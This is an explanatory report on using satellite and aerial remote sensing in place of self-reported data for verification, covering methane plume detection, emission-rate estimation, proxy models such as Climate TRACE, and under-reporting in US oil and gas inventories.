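# Independent remote sensing as a substitute for self-reported data in verification

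## Self-reports, remote observation and the ways to combine them

Verification means checking whether a party has complied with a law or treaty that binds it. Much of it starts with those parties' own reports. Factories report their emissions, states declare their nuclear material and, under newer rules, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) notify authorities of their largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Satellites, aircraft and networks of ground instruments now measure some of the same things without the reporting party's help. How far these measurements can replace a mandatory report depends on what the report is for, what the instruments can detect and who controls the instruments.

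### What a verification regime does

A verification regime has four parts: a rule, a duty to report, a check on the report and a consequence for breaking the rule. The US state of Colorado's regulation of oil and gas producers has all four. *Improving the Control of Methane Emissions Using Satellite Data* (Parson, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state caps each producer's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output. Each producer files an inventory of its emissions, a state-accredited auditor certifies it, and a producer that exceeds the cap must make up the difference with extra cuts the following year.

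Checking self-reports can deter violations even when it finds none. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, counts deterrence through the risk of early detection among its purposes, though it acknowledges that nobody can really quantify the effect.

A self-report, usually called a declaration in treaties, is a statement that a regulated party must make about its own activity. Most self-reports give quantities, dates and places, and they need not admit wrongdoing. Regulators ask for them because the reporter knows most about the activity and pays for the measurement. A plant manager knows which equipment ran, for how long and on what fuel, and an outsider would have to reconstruct all of that. Regulators also oversee too many parties to inspect them all regularly. SEJournal, the magazine of the US Society of Environmental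 Journalists, puts the number of businesses and institutions that could break American environmental laws in the hundreds of thousands. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long combined self-monitoring reports with site inspections and permits.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to an economic model in which an authority catches offenders only some of the time. They found that it saves enforcement resources and spares offenders the risk of an uncertain fine. Suppose, for example, that a plant that breaks a rule has a one-in-ten chance of being fined $100,000, for an expected cost of $10,000. If it can instead report itself and pay a fixed $10,000, reporting costs no more on average than hiding. Deterrence stays the same, and the authority doesn't have to track down anyone who reports. This works only if the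 risk of being caught is real. If nobody checks, a plant that stays silent risks no fine and has no reason to report, so self-reporting always depends on some other source of evidence.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that reporting requirements are useful even when a state lies, because they force it to lie in detail, and detailed lies are easier to disprove. If a state declares only its total number of missiles, an opponent must know about many of its bases to refute the figure, but inspecting a single base can be enough if the state has declared the number at each one.

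A wrong figure does not prove bad faith. Operators often calculate their reported emissions by multiplying a level of activity, such as barrels of oil produced, by an emission factor (the amount of gas that earlier research associated with each barrel) and adding up the results across sources. If the factor is out of date or unrepresentative, an honest operator will report a false total.

Checks on such reports have traditionally meant examining the reporter's records or inspecting its site, both of which require the reporter to give access. In 1993, for instance, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that EPA inspections include a review of supporting documents to catch fraud in the sampling data that companies submitted.

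### Measuring from a distance

Remote sensing is measurement from a distance, by satellite, aircraft or ground station, without entering the site or needing the operator's cooperation. NASA's introductory guide *What is Remote Sensing?* distinguishes passive instruments, which record natural energy such as reflected sunlight, from active ones, which send out their own signal and record what comes back.

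Optical cameras passively record visible light. They show buildings, vehicles and construction work, but only by day and under a clear sky. Thermal infrared sensors detect the heat a surface gives off, which can indicate, day or night, whether a furnace or a cooling system is running, though thick cloud blocks them too. Radar is active, meaning that it supplies its own illumination, so it works in darkness. It mostly uses microwaves, which pass through cloud.

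Gas spectrometers split incoming light into narrow bands of wavelength. Methane absorbs light at specific wavelengths, so sunlight that has passed through it is dimmer at those wavelengths. As Parson and colleagues explain, analysts use a model of how gases absorb and re-emit radiation to work back from the measured brightness to the amount of methane in the column of air below the instrument. They then convert a map of these columns into an emission rate for a particular source or area. The satellite's figure is therefore also an inference, with its own sources of error. Most of these spectrometers get no reading at night, through cloud, or over surfaces as bright as snow or as dark as open water.

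Ground stations can also take measurements from a great distance. The network that monitors for nuclear weapon tests has about 300 stations. According to Baker, they detect acoustic waves and airborne particles, which analysts use to locate explosions.

Spatial resolution and revisit time limit what a satellite can contribute. Spatial resolution is the size of the patch of ground that one pixel represents. Most bands of MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites, have pixels a kilometre wide, which are too coarse to show a factory, while an image with 30-metre pixels can show its outline. Revisit time is the interval between observations of the same place. NASA gives one to two days for MODIS and 16 days for the Landsat 8 satellite. An instrument built for fine detail takes longer to return because it covers a narrower strip of ground on each orbit. With a 16-day revisit, a satellite passes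 over a given factory about 23 times a year. Cloud will obscure the factory on some of those passes, and a leak that lasts a single day has roughly a one-in-sixteen chance of coinciding with a pass.

### Replacing, checking and triggering

An observation can replace a report, check it, or trigger an inquiry. A hypothetical factory illustrates the difference. It must report its methane emissions once a year, similar to the main requirement of the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. For last year it reports 1,750 tonnes, or an average of about 200 kilograms an hour. During the same year, a satellite outside the company's control made 20 usable measurements of the site.

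Under *replacement*, the factory files nothing. The regulator averages the 20 measurements, gets 300 kilograms an hour, multiplies by the 8,760 hours in a year and enters about 2,600 tonnes in the register. Any limit or charge applies to that number. The method assumes that emissions at those 20 moments resemble emissions during the thousands of unobserved hours, which may not be true. Many satellites in polar orbit cross a given place at the same solar time on every visit, so a satellite that always passes in the morning could miss a factory venting its tanks in the evening.

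When a regulator uses remote observation to check self-reports, the factory's reported 1,750 tonnes remains the official figure unless the regulator can show that it is wrong. The regulator compares it with the observed estimate of 2,600 tonnes, allowing for that estimate's margin of error. If the margin is 1,000 tonnes either way, the two figures are compatible and the report stands. If it is 300 tonnes, the factory has to explain the difference.

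Remote observation can trigger an inquiry. Suppose one satellite pass shows a plume of 3,000 kilograms an hour. The regulator sends an inspector, who finds a valve stuck open, and the factory closes it. If the release had lasted ten hours, it would have added 30 tonnes, less than 2 per cent of the reported annual total, so comparing annual figures would not have revealed it. The satellite data only had to be good enough to justify a visit, which does not require an annual total or a very precise hourly rate.

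In November 2024, a satellite alert system run by the United Nations' International Methane Emissions Observatory flagged a well in the Argentine province of Chubut that was leaking an estimated 4.2 tons of methane an hour. An on-site inspection confirmed the leak, and the owner repaired it within weeks. Verifiers of nuclear treaties can also follow up when a satellite image is suggestive but ambiguous. Baker notes that they can often ask the state for more information and, under some agreements, can demand an inspection at almost any location.

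Replacing self-reports with remote observation requires much stronger evidence, because there is no inspector or second figure to fall back on if the observation is wrong. The methane rules that Parson and colleagues examined do not go that far. Colorado lets producers use satellite data to supplement other measurements but, for the current reporting period, forbids them to make it their sole or central method. Chubut had not yet written its detailed rules when the paper appeared, but Parson and colleagues expected a similar restriction there. Their reason is that remote sensing alone cannot give a reliable and complete picture of a region's emissions, since some sources are intermittent or spread thinly over a wide area, and weather and sun angle interfere with observation. Replacement also loses some of what the report supplied, including the operator's knowledge of why emissions rose and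 the detailed claims that an inspector could test.

### Remote and independent

Remote evidence is not necessarily independent, though the two are easily confused because the best-known satellites belong to governments. Evidence is independent when the reporter controls neither its collection nor its analysis. A company that buys satellite images of its own wells, picks the analyst and submits the result has remote data that are not independent. An outside inspector with a hand-held gas detector collects independent evidence on site.

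| | Reporter controls collection or analysis | Reporter controls neither |
|---|---|---|
| **From a distance** | A company's own satellite or aircraft survey | A regulator's satellite |
| **On the site** | The company's meter readings | An outside inspector's measurements |

Colorado's producers can fall in the top left cell. They may design their own measurement programmes, including satellite data, and the state relies on third-party audits and its own review to check the results. For landfills, however, a rule the state proposed in April 2025 would require operators to use approved outside firms for any remote monitoring. A firm that depends on the operator for its next contract is still less independent than one that the regulator picks and pays.

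On-site inspections also vary in how independent they are. Baker reports that in some nuclear inspections the host state escorts the inspectors, controls their travel and supplies some of their equipment, which the inspectors may then test against calibration standards to check for tampering. Open data provide a different check, because anyone who doubts a company's reading of them can repeat the analysis. NASA, for example, releases its Earth observation data without restriction.

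An independent observer can still have an interest in the result. For example, a state may photograph a rival's missile bases with its own satellites, which are part of what treaties call national technical means. The observed state does not control this evidence, but a rival collects it.

### Correctness, completeness and three standards

A report can fail on correctness or completeness. Correctness means that what the party declared is true. If the invented factory reports 100 tonnes of methane from a storage tank that released 300, the report is incorrect. Completeness means that the party declared everything it had to declare. If the factory reports that tank accurately but leaves out another one behind the boiler house, the report is incomplete even though every line is true.

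The terms come from nuclear verification, where IAEA training slides link correctness to declared nuclear material and completeness to the absence of undeclared material. The agency's yearly conclusions show how much harder completeness is to establish. In 2024, 137 states had in force both the standard comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency access to more information and more locations. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it drew that conclusion only for declared material. It was still evaluating whether those states had any undeclared material or activities, and was not accusing them of having any.

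A verifier can test whether a self-report is correct by measuring at known sites, but testing whether it is complete requires searching places where the reporter claims to have nothing. Satellites suit this search better than inspectors do because they can scan large areas, including places that ground teams cannot easily reach. But an image that shows no activity is weak evidence of its absence if the activity is small, indoors or intermittent.

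Self-reports, observations and combinations of the two can be compared on accuracy, coverage and trust. Accuracy is how close a figure comes to the true value. Coverage is the share of sites, hours and kinds of activity that the evidence reaches. Trust is whether the people who must act on a figure, including those it puts at a disadvantage, have good reason to accept it. A single source is rarely best on all three. The factory's own meter may be the most accurate instrument available and may run every hour of the year, but its readings will not settle a dispute if the company could have altered them. The regulator's satellite avoids that problem, but it provides only 20 measurements, each with a wider margin of error.

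## What must hold before a signal can stand in for a reported figure

A satellite measures light. The law usually concerns something quite different, such as how many tonnes of methane a particular company released in a calendar year. Getting from one to the other takes five steps:

1. Signature: the activity changes something that an instrument can sense from a distance.
2. Detection: the instrument picks up the change despite weather and background noise.
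3. Conversion: a model turns the reading into a physical quantity, such as kilograms of gas per hour.
4. Attribution: the regulator links that quantity to the party legally responsible for it.
5. Scaling: a handful of snapshots becomes a total for the whole reporting period.

Each step rests on a premise that can be false, and the observation can replace the report only if all five premises hold. If each premise held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 60%.

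### Finding a methane plume

Methane has a usable signature because it absorbs sunlight at known infrared wavelengths. Detection is harder because ordinary air also contains about 1.9 parts per million of methane, or roughly 11 grams above each square metre of ground. Analysts therefore look for an excess over the surroundings. For one of the satellites it uses, *Daily detection and quantification of methane leaks using Sentinel-3* (2022) subtracts the scene's median methane column from the column in each plume pixel.

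Suppose a satellite with 30-metre pixels passes over the factory from the earlier example and detects excess methane in 100 adjoining pixels. The plume covers 90,000 square metres and contains 15 kilograms of excess methane. That is about 0.17 grams per square metre, or 1.5 per cent of the background methane, so a patch of ground that is slightly darker at the wavelengths that methane absorbs can be mistaken for methane.

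To test detection, researchers release metered amounts of methane while satellites pass over, without telling the analysts whether or how much they released. Researchers from Stanford and the University of Michigan ran such a test throughout 2025, with twelve satellite systems and fifteen teams of analysts. *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* reports which releases were detected and which were missed. The table combines some of these results with those from the first blind test of methane satellites, held in a desert, and those from *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026), which used machine learning to analyze images from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station.

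| Instrument | Pixel width | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| GHGSat (commercial, built for methane) | 25 m | Measured a release of 200 kg/h to within 13%; found about 92% of releases in 2025 |
| Tanager-1 (built for methane) | 30 m | Found all 31 releases that its own team analysed in 2025 |
| EMIT | 60 m | Found five of seven releases, of roughly 300–1,000 kg/h for each metre per second of wind |
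| Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 (general land imaging) | 20–30 m | Smallest release found in the desert test: 1,400 kg/h |
| TROPOMI (on Sentinel-5P) | several km | Left out of the 2025 test because the equipment could not release enough gas for it to detect |

An instrument's detection limit is the smallest release it finds reliably under stated conditions, not the smallest it has ever found. Wind is one of those conditions, because it thins the plume. In a wind of three metres per second, the EMIT range corresponds to about 900 to 3,000 kilograms an hour. GHGSat could detect a factory that emits 300 kilograms an hour, but EMIT, Sentinel-2 and Landsat probably could not.

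The limit also depends on who analyses the image. In the 2025 test, the company Orbio Earth found 76 per cent of the releases using Sentinel-2 data, but also reported methane in more than half of the scenes that had none. The UN observatory whose alert led to the repair in Chubut found one release out of 63 and raised no false alarms. Across all satellites, AI-based methods reported methane in 19 per cent of the scenes that had none and other methods in 4 per cent, though the gap was not statistically significant for the methane-specific satellites and the other fine spectrometers. An alert service can choose its own balance between missed releases and false alarms, but if the observation sets a company's legal figure, a false alarm means the company is charged for gas that nobody released.

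These tests overstate how well satellites detect releases, because the analysts knew where to look. SRON, the Dutch space research institute, noted cases in which it could see a faint excess at the release site but would not have reported it in ordinary monitoring.

### From a plume to a rate

The 15 kilograms over the factory are not yet an emission rate. A small leak in nearly still air and a large one in a strong wind can leave the same mass of gas overhead. *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) uses a common formula to separate them:

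emission rate = excess mass × effective wind speed ÷ plume length

The plume length is the square root of the plume's area, here 300 metres. Researchers set the effective wind speed so that the formula gives the correct rate for simulated plumes whose true rate they know. For EnMAP, a German satellite with 30-metre pixels, it is 0.37 times the wind speed ten metres above the ground, plus 0.69. A wind of 3 metres per second gives an effective speed of 1.8 metres per second. At that speed gas takes 167 seconds to travel 300 metres, so to sustain the plume the factory must be releasing 15 kilograms every 167 seconds, or 324 kilograms an hour.

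Alternatively, analysts draw lines across the plume at right angles to the wind, add up the excess along each line and multiply by the wind speed.

Both methods need the wind speed, which these satellites do not measure. Most analysts take it from a weather model, which may miss conditions at the site. If the wind over the factory was actually 4 metres per second, the rate was 391 kilograms an hour, a fifth higher. *Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that wind can be the largest source of error and can limit precision to around 30 per cent.

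Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the wind contributes an error of 30 per cent, the instrument 15 and the method 15, the total is about 37 per cent. Halving the instrument's error reduces the total only to about 34 per cent, so a better instrument helps little unless someone also measures the wind.

The estimate also depends on the calibration. For EMIT in a wind of 3 metres per second, SRON's calibration gives an effective speed of 1.48 metres per second and the Polytechnic University of Valencia's gives 1.33. The one in *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions*, which assumes that gas is seeping from a whole area rather than a single point, gives 2.02. With the factory's 15 kilograms and 300 metres, these speeds produce estimates of 266, 239 and 364 kilograms an hour. Each calibration goes with its own way of drawing the plume's edge, so the real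 disagreement may be smaller. Calibrations can also be revised. The UN observatory changed its EMIT calibration during the 2025 test, and the new version would have lowered the estimates it had already submitted. A company whose fees depended on such an estimate would have reason to ask which calibration the law required.

In an earlier trial with 82 releases, *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, 55 per cent of the estimates were within ±50 per cent of the metered value. The other 45 per cent were further off, although the analysts had found the plume.

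### From one pass to a year

A plume from the factory is simple to attribute. Analysts look for the source at the plume's upwind end, and 30-metre pixels are usually fine enough to identify a single site, whose operator the regulator can find in its permit records. Coarser instruments leave more doubt about the source's location, which makes the estimated emission rate less certain too. *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021), which relied on Sentinel-5P, accounted for this by shifting the assumed source by one pixel in each direction and comparing the nine resulting rates.

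Scaling a single measurement up to an annual total can introduce more error than uncertainty about the wind. If the factory emitted 324 kilograms every hour of the year, its annual total would be about 2,840 tonnes, but one pass cannot show whether it did. A site that vents 3,000 kilograms an hour for a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise averages 300 kilograms an hour, or about 2,600 tonnes a year. If a satellite passed over this site 20 times at random moments and measured every plume perfectly, it would still have a 12 per cent chance of never catching it venting, which would put the annual estimate at zero. It would also have a 13 per cent chance of catching it venting on four or more passes, which would make the estimate at least twice the true total.

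More passes reduce this error and average out random errors in the wind estimates. A 30 per cent error on each pass shrinks to about 7 per cent over 20 independent passes. More passes don't correct a faulty calibration, because it pushes every estimate in the same direction.

The rule must also say in advance how to count a pass that detects nothing. Suppose that 8 passes over the factory show an average of 500 kilograms an hour and 12 show nothing, with an instrument that misses anything below 200. If the regulator counts the blank passes as zero, the annual total is about 1,750 tonnes, which matches the factory's report. If it counts them as 200 kilograms an hour, the same data give a total of about 2,800 tonnes.

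Averaging over a larger area makes scaling easier. Parson and colleagues point out that emissions from areas tens of kilometres across vary less than individual leaks, so estimates can draw on many repeated observations. But an area that size may contain many operators, which makes it harder to attribute the emissions to any one of them.

### Estimating from a proxy

Methane instruments detect the regulated gas itself. Carbon dioxide from power plants is harder to measure this way, because oceans, soils and forests also release and absorb it. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) cites an earlier attempt with the OCO-2 satellite that produced only twenty snapshots of fourteen large plants between 2014 and 2018.

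The usual alternative is a proxy, something visible from which analysts infer a quantity they cannot observe. Those who estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its cooling fans use one. So does Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups, companies and non-profits that publishes emission estimates for individual sources worldwide. Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, give its basic calculation:

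emissions = capacity × capacity factor × emission factor

Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and the capacity factor is the share of it that the plant used. A coal plant of 1,000 megawatts that runs at 60 per cent of capacity generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours in a year. With an assumed emission factor of 0.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 5 million tonnes.

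*Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions* describes a method in which satellite images supply only the capacity factor. Water vapour is a better guide to it than smoke, because efficient plants with good filters give off little smoke that a camera can pick up. The vapour rises from large cooling towers, and from chimneys where a wet scrubber removes sulphur from the exhaust. One set of models classifies each image by whether the plant is on, and another estimates how hard it is running. A further model combines these results into an average for the preceding 30 days. Analysts then multiply this average by the plant's listed capacity and by an emission factor for its country, fuel and type of equipment.

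Using a proxy also requires assuming that what is visible, such as a power plant's vapour plume, keeps a stable relation to what is regulated, such as its carbon dioxide emissions. Vapour is hard to see in hot, dry air, so the scrubber models discard every image taken at 32°C or above. The satellites pass in mid-morning, so the estimates are too low for a plant that runs hardest in the evening. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions* acknowledges that the models assume a plant's scrubber runs whenever the plant does, so they tend to underestimate emissions from a plant that burns coal with its scrubber off. An operator who breaks a sulphur rule this way may therefore appear to emit less carbon dioxide.

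The developers compared their annual estimates with reported emissions from 207 plants in 17 countries and found a typical error (root mean square) of 2.04 million tonnes. That would be about 40 per cent of emissions from the 5-million-tonne plant above. Lancellotti and colleagues give a lower average error of 1.25 million tonnes for 7,163 plants, some of which emit very little.

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, an outside comparison with US data for 2019, found that Climate TRACE's AI-based method did well on average but poorly for individual plants. Across the 65 plants where it was used, the average difference from the reference data was −1.1 per cent, but the standard deviation was 46 per cent. Errors of that kind largely cancel in a national total, but a bill based on one plant's estimate could be far off. For the other 1,726 plants, the estimates averaged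 50 per cent too low, mainly because Climate TRACE had assumed a national average capacity factor for each plant instead of deriving it from observations.

### When the model learns from reports

A model that estimates a plant's electricity output from its plume must first be trained on examples where the output is known. Climate TRACE's developers trained theirs on satellite images paired with the output that plants in the United States, Europe and Australia had reported for the same hour. The relation between image and output therefore comes from the operators' own figures, even though the images are independent of the operators.

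If every plant in the training data understated its output by 10 per cent, the model would learn to estimate 540 megawatts from the plume of a plant generating 600, and would make the same error with similar plumes. More images would not correct the error. Testing the model on other plants that under-report in the same way would not reveal it, because their reports would match the model's estimates. Random errors in the reports are less harmful because they tend to average out.

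The estimates are therefore only partly independent. A plant outside the training data cannot lower its own estimate by filing a false report, so the model can still expose one operator whose figures are out of line with everybody else's. It is much weaker as a test of whether operators as a group report honestly. It is also much weaker when applied to a country whose plants run differently. About 93 per cent of the training plants were in the United States and Europe, and the developers warn that the model may simply have learned how a mid-morning image relates to monthly output there.

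The reference data can have the same weakness. Northern Arizona University says its researchers, who made the US comparison, cross-calibrated their database with data from the EPA and the Department of Energy. It puts the database's uncertainty at about 15 per cent. Lancellotti and colleagues reviewed 20 global emissions datasets and found self-reported data in all of them.

A model can be trained without operators' reports. Google and the company Geolabe trained their methane models on simulated plumes inserted into real satellite images, though errors in the simulation carry over into the models. Metered releases are a better test, because the researchers control how much gas is emitted. A similar test would be hard to run on a thousand-megawatt power station.

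When the EPA moved to let fossil fuel facilities stop reporting greenhouse gases, Environmental Health News' *EPA plan to halt emissions reporting faces satellite-powered reality check* listed Climate TRACE among the independent tools already in use. Climate TRACE's power-plant models are trained on electricity output rather than emissions reports, so they could keep working after that change. If output reports disappeared too, the models could still produce estimates, but their developers would have no new data for detecting changes at the plants.

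### Forests, neighbouring wells and closed buildings

Forest clearing meets nearly all the premises. Felling trees turns dark canopy into bare ground, which even a general land-imaging satellite can show. A 20-hectare clearing fills about 220 pixels of 30 metres, so calculating its area is mostly a matter of counting pixels. The change usually lasts for months, so cloud delays detection without preventing it. Scaling to an annual total is also easy, because comparing images from January and December shows the whole year's clearing. Attribution depends on the land register and fails where ownership is unclear or an outsider felled the trees. The method also works less well for selective logging beneath an intact canopy, or where the law requires a figure in tonnes of carbon instead of hectares, because converting area to carbon requires an emission factor.

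Emissions are harder to attribute when two gas wells with different owners are 40 metres apart. EMIT may measure their combined rate accurately, but both wells could fall within one of its 60-metre pixels. Sharper images help when the wind blows across the line between the wells. When it blows along the line, gas from the upwind well drifts over the other and the plumes merge. If the combined rate is 400 kilograms an hour, the regulator cannot tell whether each owner is responsible for 200 or one is responsible for all of it. An inspector with a hand-held detector could find out in an afternoon. The regulator would not need to separate the two sources if the law set a single limit for the pair or if one company owned both wells.

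Material stored inside a building has no signature that a satellite can detect. Drums of uranium in a warehouse release no plume and need no chimney, and the walls and the air absorb their radiation before it reaches a satellite, so more sensitive instruments would not help. An image can show the size of the building, which limits how much it could hold, and lorries at the door, which suggest that something has moved, but it cannot show whether there are 500 drums inside or none.

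## Accuracy: when the observed figure is closer to the truth

When an activity has a measurable signal, a regulator may have two figures for the same source and must decide which to believe. The factory in the earlier examples reports 1,750 tonnes of methane a year, while the estimate from satellite readings is about 2,600. Neither figure is exact, and they tend to be wrong in different ways.

### Bias and random error

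Bias is error that pushes every figure in the same direction, like a scale that always reads a kilogram too low. Random error, or scatter, changes from one measurement to the next and is as likely to be too high as too low. Statisticians combine them in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures scatter. The square root of the whole sum gives a typical error in the original units.

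Suppose the factory's report is 40 per cent too low, with another 5 per cent of scatter from ordinary mistakes such as misread meters. Its typical error is √(40² + 5²), or about 40 per cent. Nearly all of that is bias, so more careful bookkeeping would hardly help. A single satellite reading with no bias but 50 per cent scatter is less accurate than the report. But averaging independent readings divides the scatter by the square root of their number, so the average of two is more accurate than the report, with a typical error of 35 per cent, and the average of four has a typical error of 25 per cent.

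If the satellite's errors follow a bell curve, even a single reading will be closer to the truth than the report about 58 per cent of the time. The reading still has the larger mean squared error, because it occasionally misses by 100 per cent or more and that measure penalises large misses heavily. These misses matter if a company has to pay a charge based on one reading, but less if the regulator only wants to know which sites to visit.

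Satellite measurements can be less accurate than self-reports for each site and still give a more accurate total. If 1,000 factories of equal size all under-report their methane by 40 per cent, their combined total is also 40 per cent too low. If a satellite measures each factory once, with a typical random error of 50 per cent, the errors largely cancel and the total is typically off by only 1.6 per cent (50 divided by the square root of 1,000). The errors cancel less when a few sites dominate. If 50 of the factories produced nearly all the methane, the error in the total would be about 7 per cent.

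Now suppose that a faulty calibration also makes every satellite reading 20 per cent too high, which averaging cannot correct.

| Source of the figure | Typical error, one site | Typical error, total of 1,000 equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Report: 40% too low, 5% scatter | 40% | 40% |
| One satellite reading per site, 50% scatter | 50% | 1.6% |
| Four readings per site | 25% | 0.8% |
| One reading per site, plus a shared 20% error | 54% | 20% |
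| Four readings per site, plus a shared 20% error | 32% | 20% |

The satellite's total is still more accurate here, because its shared error is smaller than that of the reports. If the reports were only 10 per cent too low, with the same scatter, their typical error would be 11 per cent, and no number of readings from this satellite would give a more accurate figure.

Repeated measurements reduce error in real instruments too. *Origins of Oil and Gas Sector Methane Emissions* describes a 2021 survey in which an aircraft carrying a laser instrument flew over 508 oil and gas sites in British Columbia. The 95 per cent error range was typically −69 to +113 per cent for a single pass and −46 to +54 per cent for several. For an estimate of 100 kilograms an hour, that is a range of about 31 to 213 kilograms after one pass and 54 to 154 after several.

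### Methane from American oil and gas

The US inventory of methane from oil and gas is the best-documented case of a large bias in reported emissions. The EPA compiles it by multiplying counts of equipment and activities by emission factors. The inventory is a government estimate rather than a company's declaration, but many companies calculate their own emissions in a similar way, and countries submit similar inventories under the United Nations climate convention.

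*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) compared the inventory with several years of field measurements. The researchers relied mainly on instruments placed downwind of a site, which pick up everything the site emits, and the measurement teams gave operators little or no warning. They scaled these results up to the whole country and checked their method against regional measurements, largely from aircraft, in nine production areas that supply about 30 per cent of US gas. The two methods differed by 11 per cent on average, which was within the margin of error.

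Alvarez and colleagues' national estimate for 2015 was 13 million tonnes, or 2.3 per cent of the gas produced. The EPA's was 8.1 million. The 95 per cent ranges, roughly 11 to 15 million tonnes and 7 to 10 million, do not overlap, so random error is an unlikely explanation. Most of the gap came from production sites, where Alvarez and colleagues estimated 7.6 million tonnes and the EPA 3.5 million.

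A gap like this can also change without new measurements. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* notes that the EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the difference from about 60 per cent to 70.

Aircraft have since surveyed far more sites. The Durango Herald reported on a 2024 study, led by Evan Sherwin, that used about a million aerial measurements from six US regions. Leaks averaged about 3 per cent of gas production, but Sherwin cautioned that this was not a national average. The aircraft also flew only by day, and emissions may be lower at night. If they are, the measurements overstate average emissions, and more daytime flights would not reduce that error.

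Researchers disagree about how much the time of day matters. Alvarez and colleagues thought it was unlikely to explain the national gap. Daytime measurements probably did run high in the Fayetteville shale in Arkansas, where operators were clearing liquids from an unusual number of gas wells, a job that releases methane.

The loss rates in Sherwin's six regions ranged from under 1 per cent in an area that mainly produces gas to nearly 10 per cent in a fast-growing oil area. Some of that spread may come from the way researchers calculate the rate. *Methane by the Numbers* (Johnson, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) examined six common measures of methane intensity and found that half attribute all the methane to gas production, even at wells that also produce oil. Suppose two regions each leak 100 tonnes, but one produces 10,000 tonnes of gas and the other produces 1,000 tonnes along with a great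 deal of oil. Their loss rates are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. A regulator can therefore draw a misleading comparison from accurate measurements by dividing them by the wrong quantity.

### Why the inventory runs low

A few large leaks account for much of the methane, and a small study can easily miss them. If 95 of 100 valves leak one kilogram a day and the other five leak 100 kilograms each, the true average is about 6 kilograms. A researcher who tests ten valves at random has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the big leaks. The published emission factor would then be 1 kilogram, a sixth of the true value, and anyone who used it would under-report their emissions.

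Bad luck in sampling explains only part of the bias, because a researcher who happened to find one of the five big leaks would publish a factor of about 11 kilograms, which is far too high. Alvarez and colleagues give reasons why published factors are usually too low. A tank that is venting heavily is difficult and dangerous to measure up close. Researchers also need the operator's permission to enter a site, and operators with cleaner sites are probably more willing to grant it. Workers may fix problems or take more care when they know a measurement team is coming.

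Malfunctions seem to cause many of the largest leaks. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, simulated the emissions of every component at gas production sites in the Barnett Shale in Texas. Their total was two-thirds of what independent measurements of whole sites had shown. Some operations release a lot of gas by design, but they happen less than a tenth as often as needed to explain the high readings.

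An aerial survey with infrared cameras, which Alvarez and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. It covered about 8,000 production sites and found large plumes at only 4 per cent of them. Hatches and vents on storage tanks accounted for 90 per cent of the sightings. The cameras never detected emissions from the two largest sources in the EPA's inventory, routine equipment leaks and pneumatic controllers (devices that use gas pressure to operate valves).

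It is less clear how much of the gap comes from outdated emission factors. Alvarez and colleagues replaced the EPA's factors with newer measurements of individual components and got a total for production within about 10 per cent of the EPA's. They concluded that old factors were not the main problem, and that such inventories systematically miss abnormal conditions.

Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021), however, argued in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions* that adding up emissions from individual components works well enough if the data include the rare large leaks. They assembled about 3,700 component measurements from six studies, drew random samples from them repeatedly so that large leaks counted in proportion, and scaled the results up to about a million wells. They estimated that production sites emit 6.6 million tonnes of methane a year,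 compared with 3.6 million in the EPA's revised inventory.

Part of this disagreement is about what makes a factor outdated. Even a factor from last year's study is too low if the study found no large leaks.

Rutherford and colleagues attributed about 2.3 million tonnes more methane to storage tanks than the EPA did and 1.4 million more to equipment leaks, partly offset by lower estimates for other sources. The largest 5 per cent of emission events contributed about as much methane as the whole gap between the two estimates. These explanations overlap, since a tank hatch stuck open can be both a tank emission and one of the largest events, so nobody can cleanly divide the gap between poor emission factors and rare large leaks. Some of the data are also thin. All the tank measurements came from a single campaign around Fort Worth, Texas, and the counts of components per piece of equipment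 relied heavily on the same early-1990s data that the EPA used.

This evidence explains how a large gap can arise without anyone lying, because an operator who uses the official factors will underreport whenever something breaks. The same happens in other industries. Parson and colleagues note that landfill models omit leaks, incomplete flaring and poorly performing gas collection systems, so reported landfill emissions are probably routinely too low.

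Company reports can be badly wrong too. *Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities*, which used an aerial survey of 962 heavy-oil sites in Saskatchewan, concluded that operators significantly under-reported the methane they vented. High-emitting wells of low or negative economic value were the main contributors. The final sample included 135 shut-in (non-producing) wells, a type that earlier truck-based measurements had suggested could be important emitters. A company might honestly assume that an idle well emits nothing, so to show deceit, a regulator needs evidence of what the company knew, such as an inspection record that mentions an open hatch.

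### Power stations and the dispute over Climate TRACE

For large American power stations, by contrast, the self-reported data are usually better. Under the federal Acid Rain Program, stations report their carbon dioxide emissions for every hour, either measured by monitors in the chimney or calculated from fuel records. Most also tell the Department of Energy each month how much fuel they received and burned. The carbon in a tonne of fuel is much more predictable than the leak from a valve, so fuel records are a useful check on the chimney monitor. Because each station reports its own emissions throughout the year, nobody has to extrapolate from a few satellite passes or work out which station the emissions came from.

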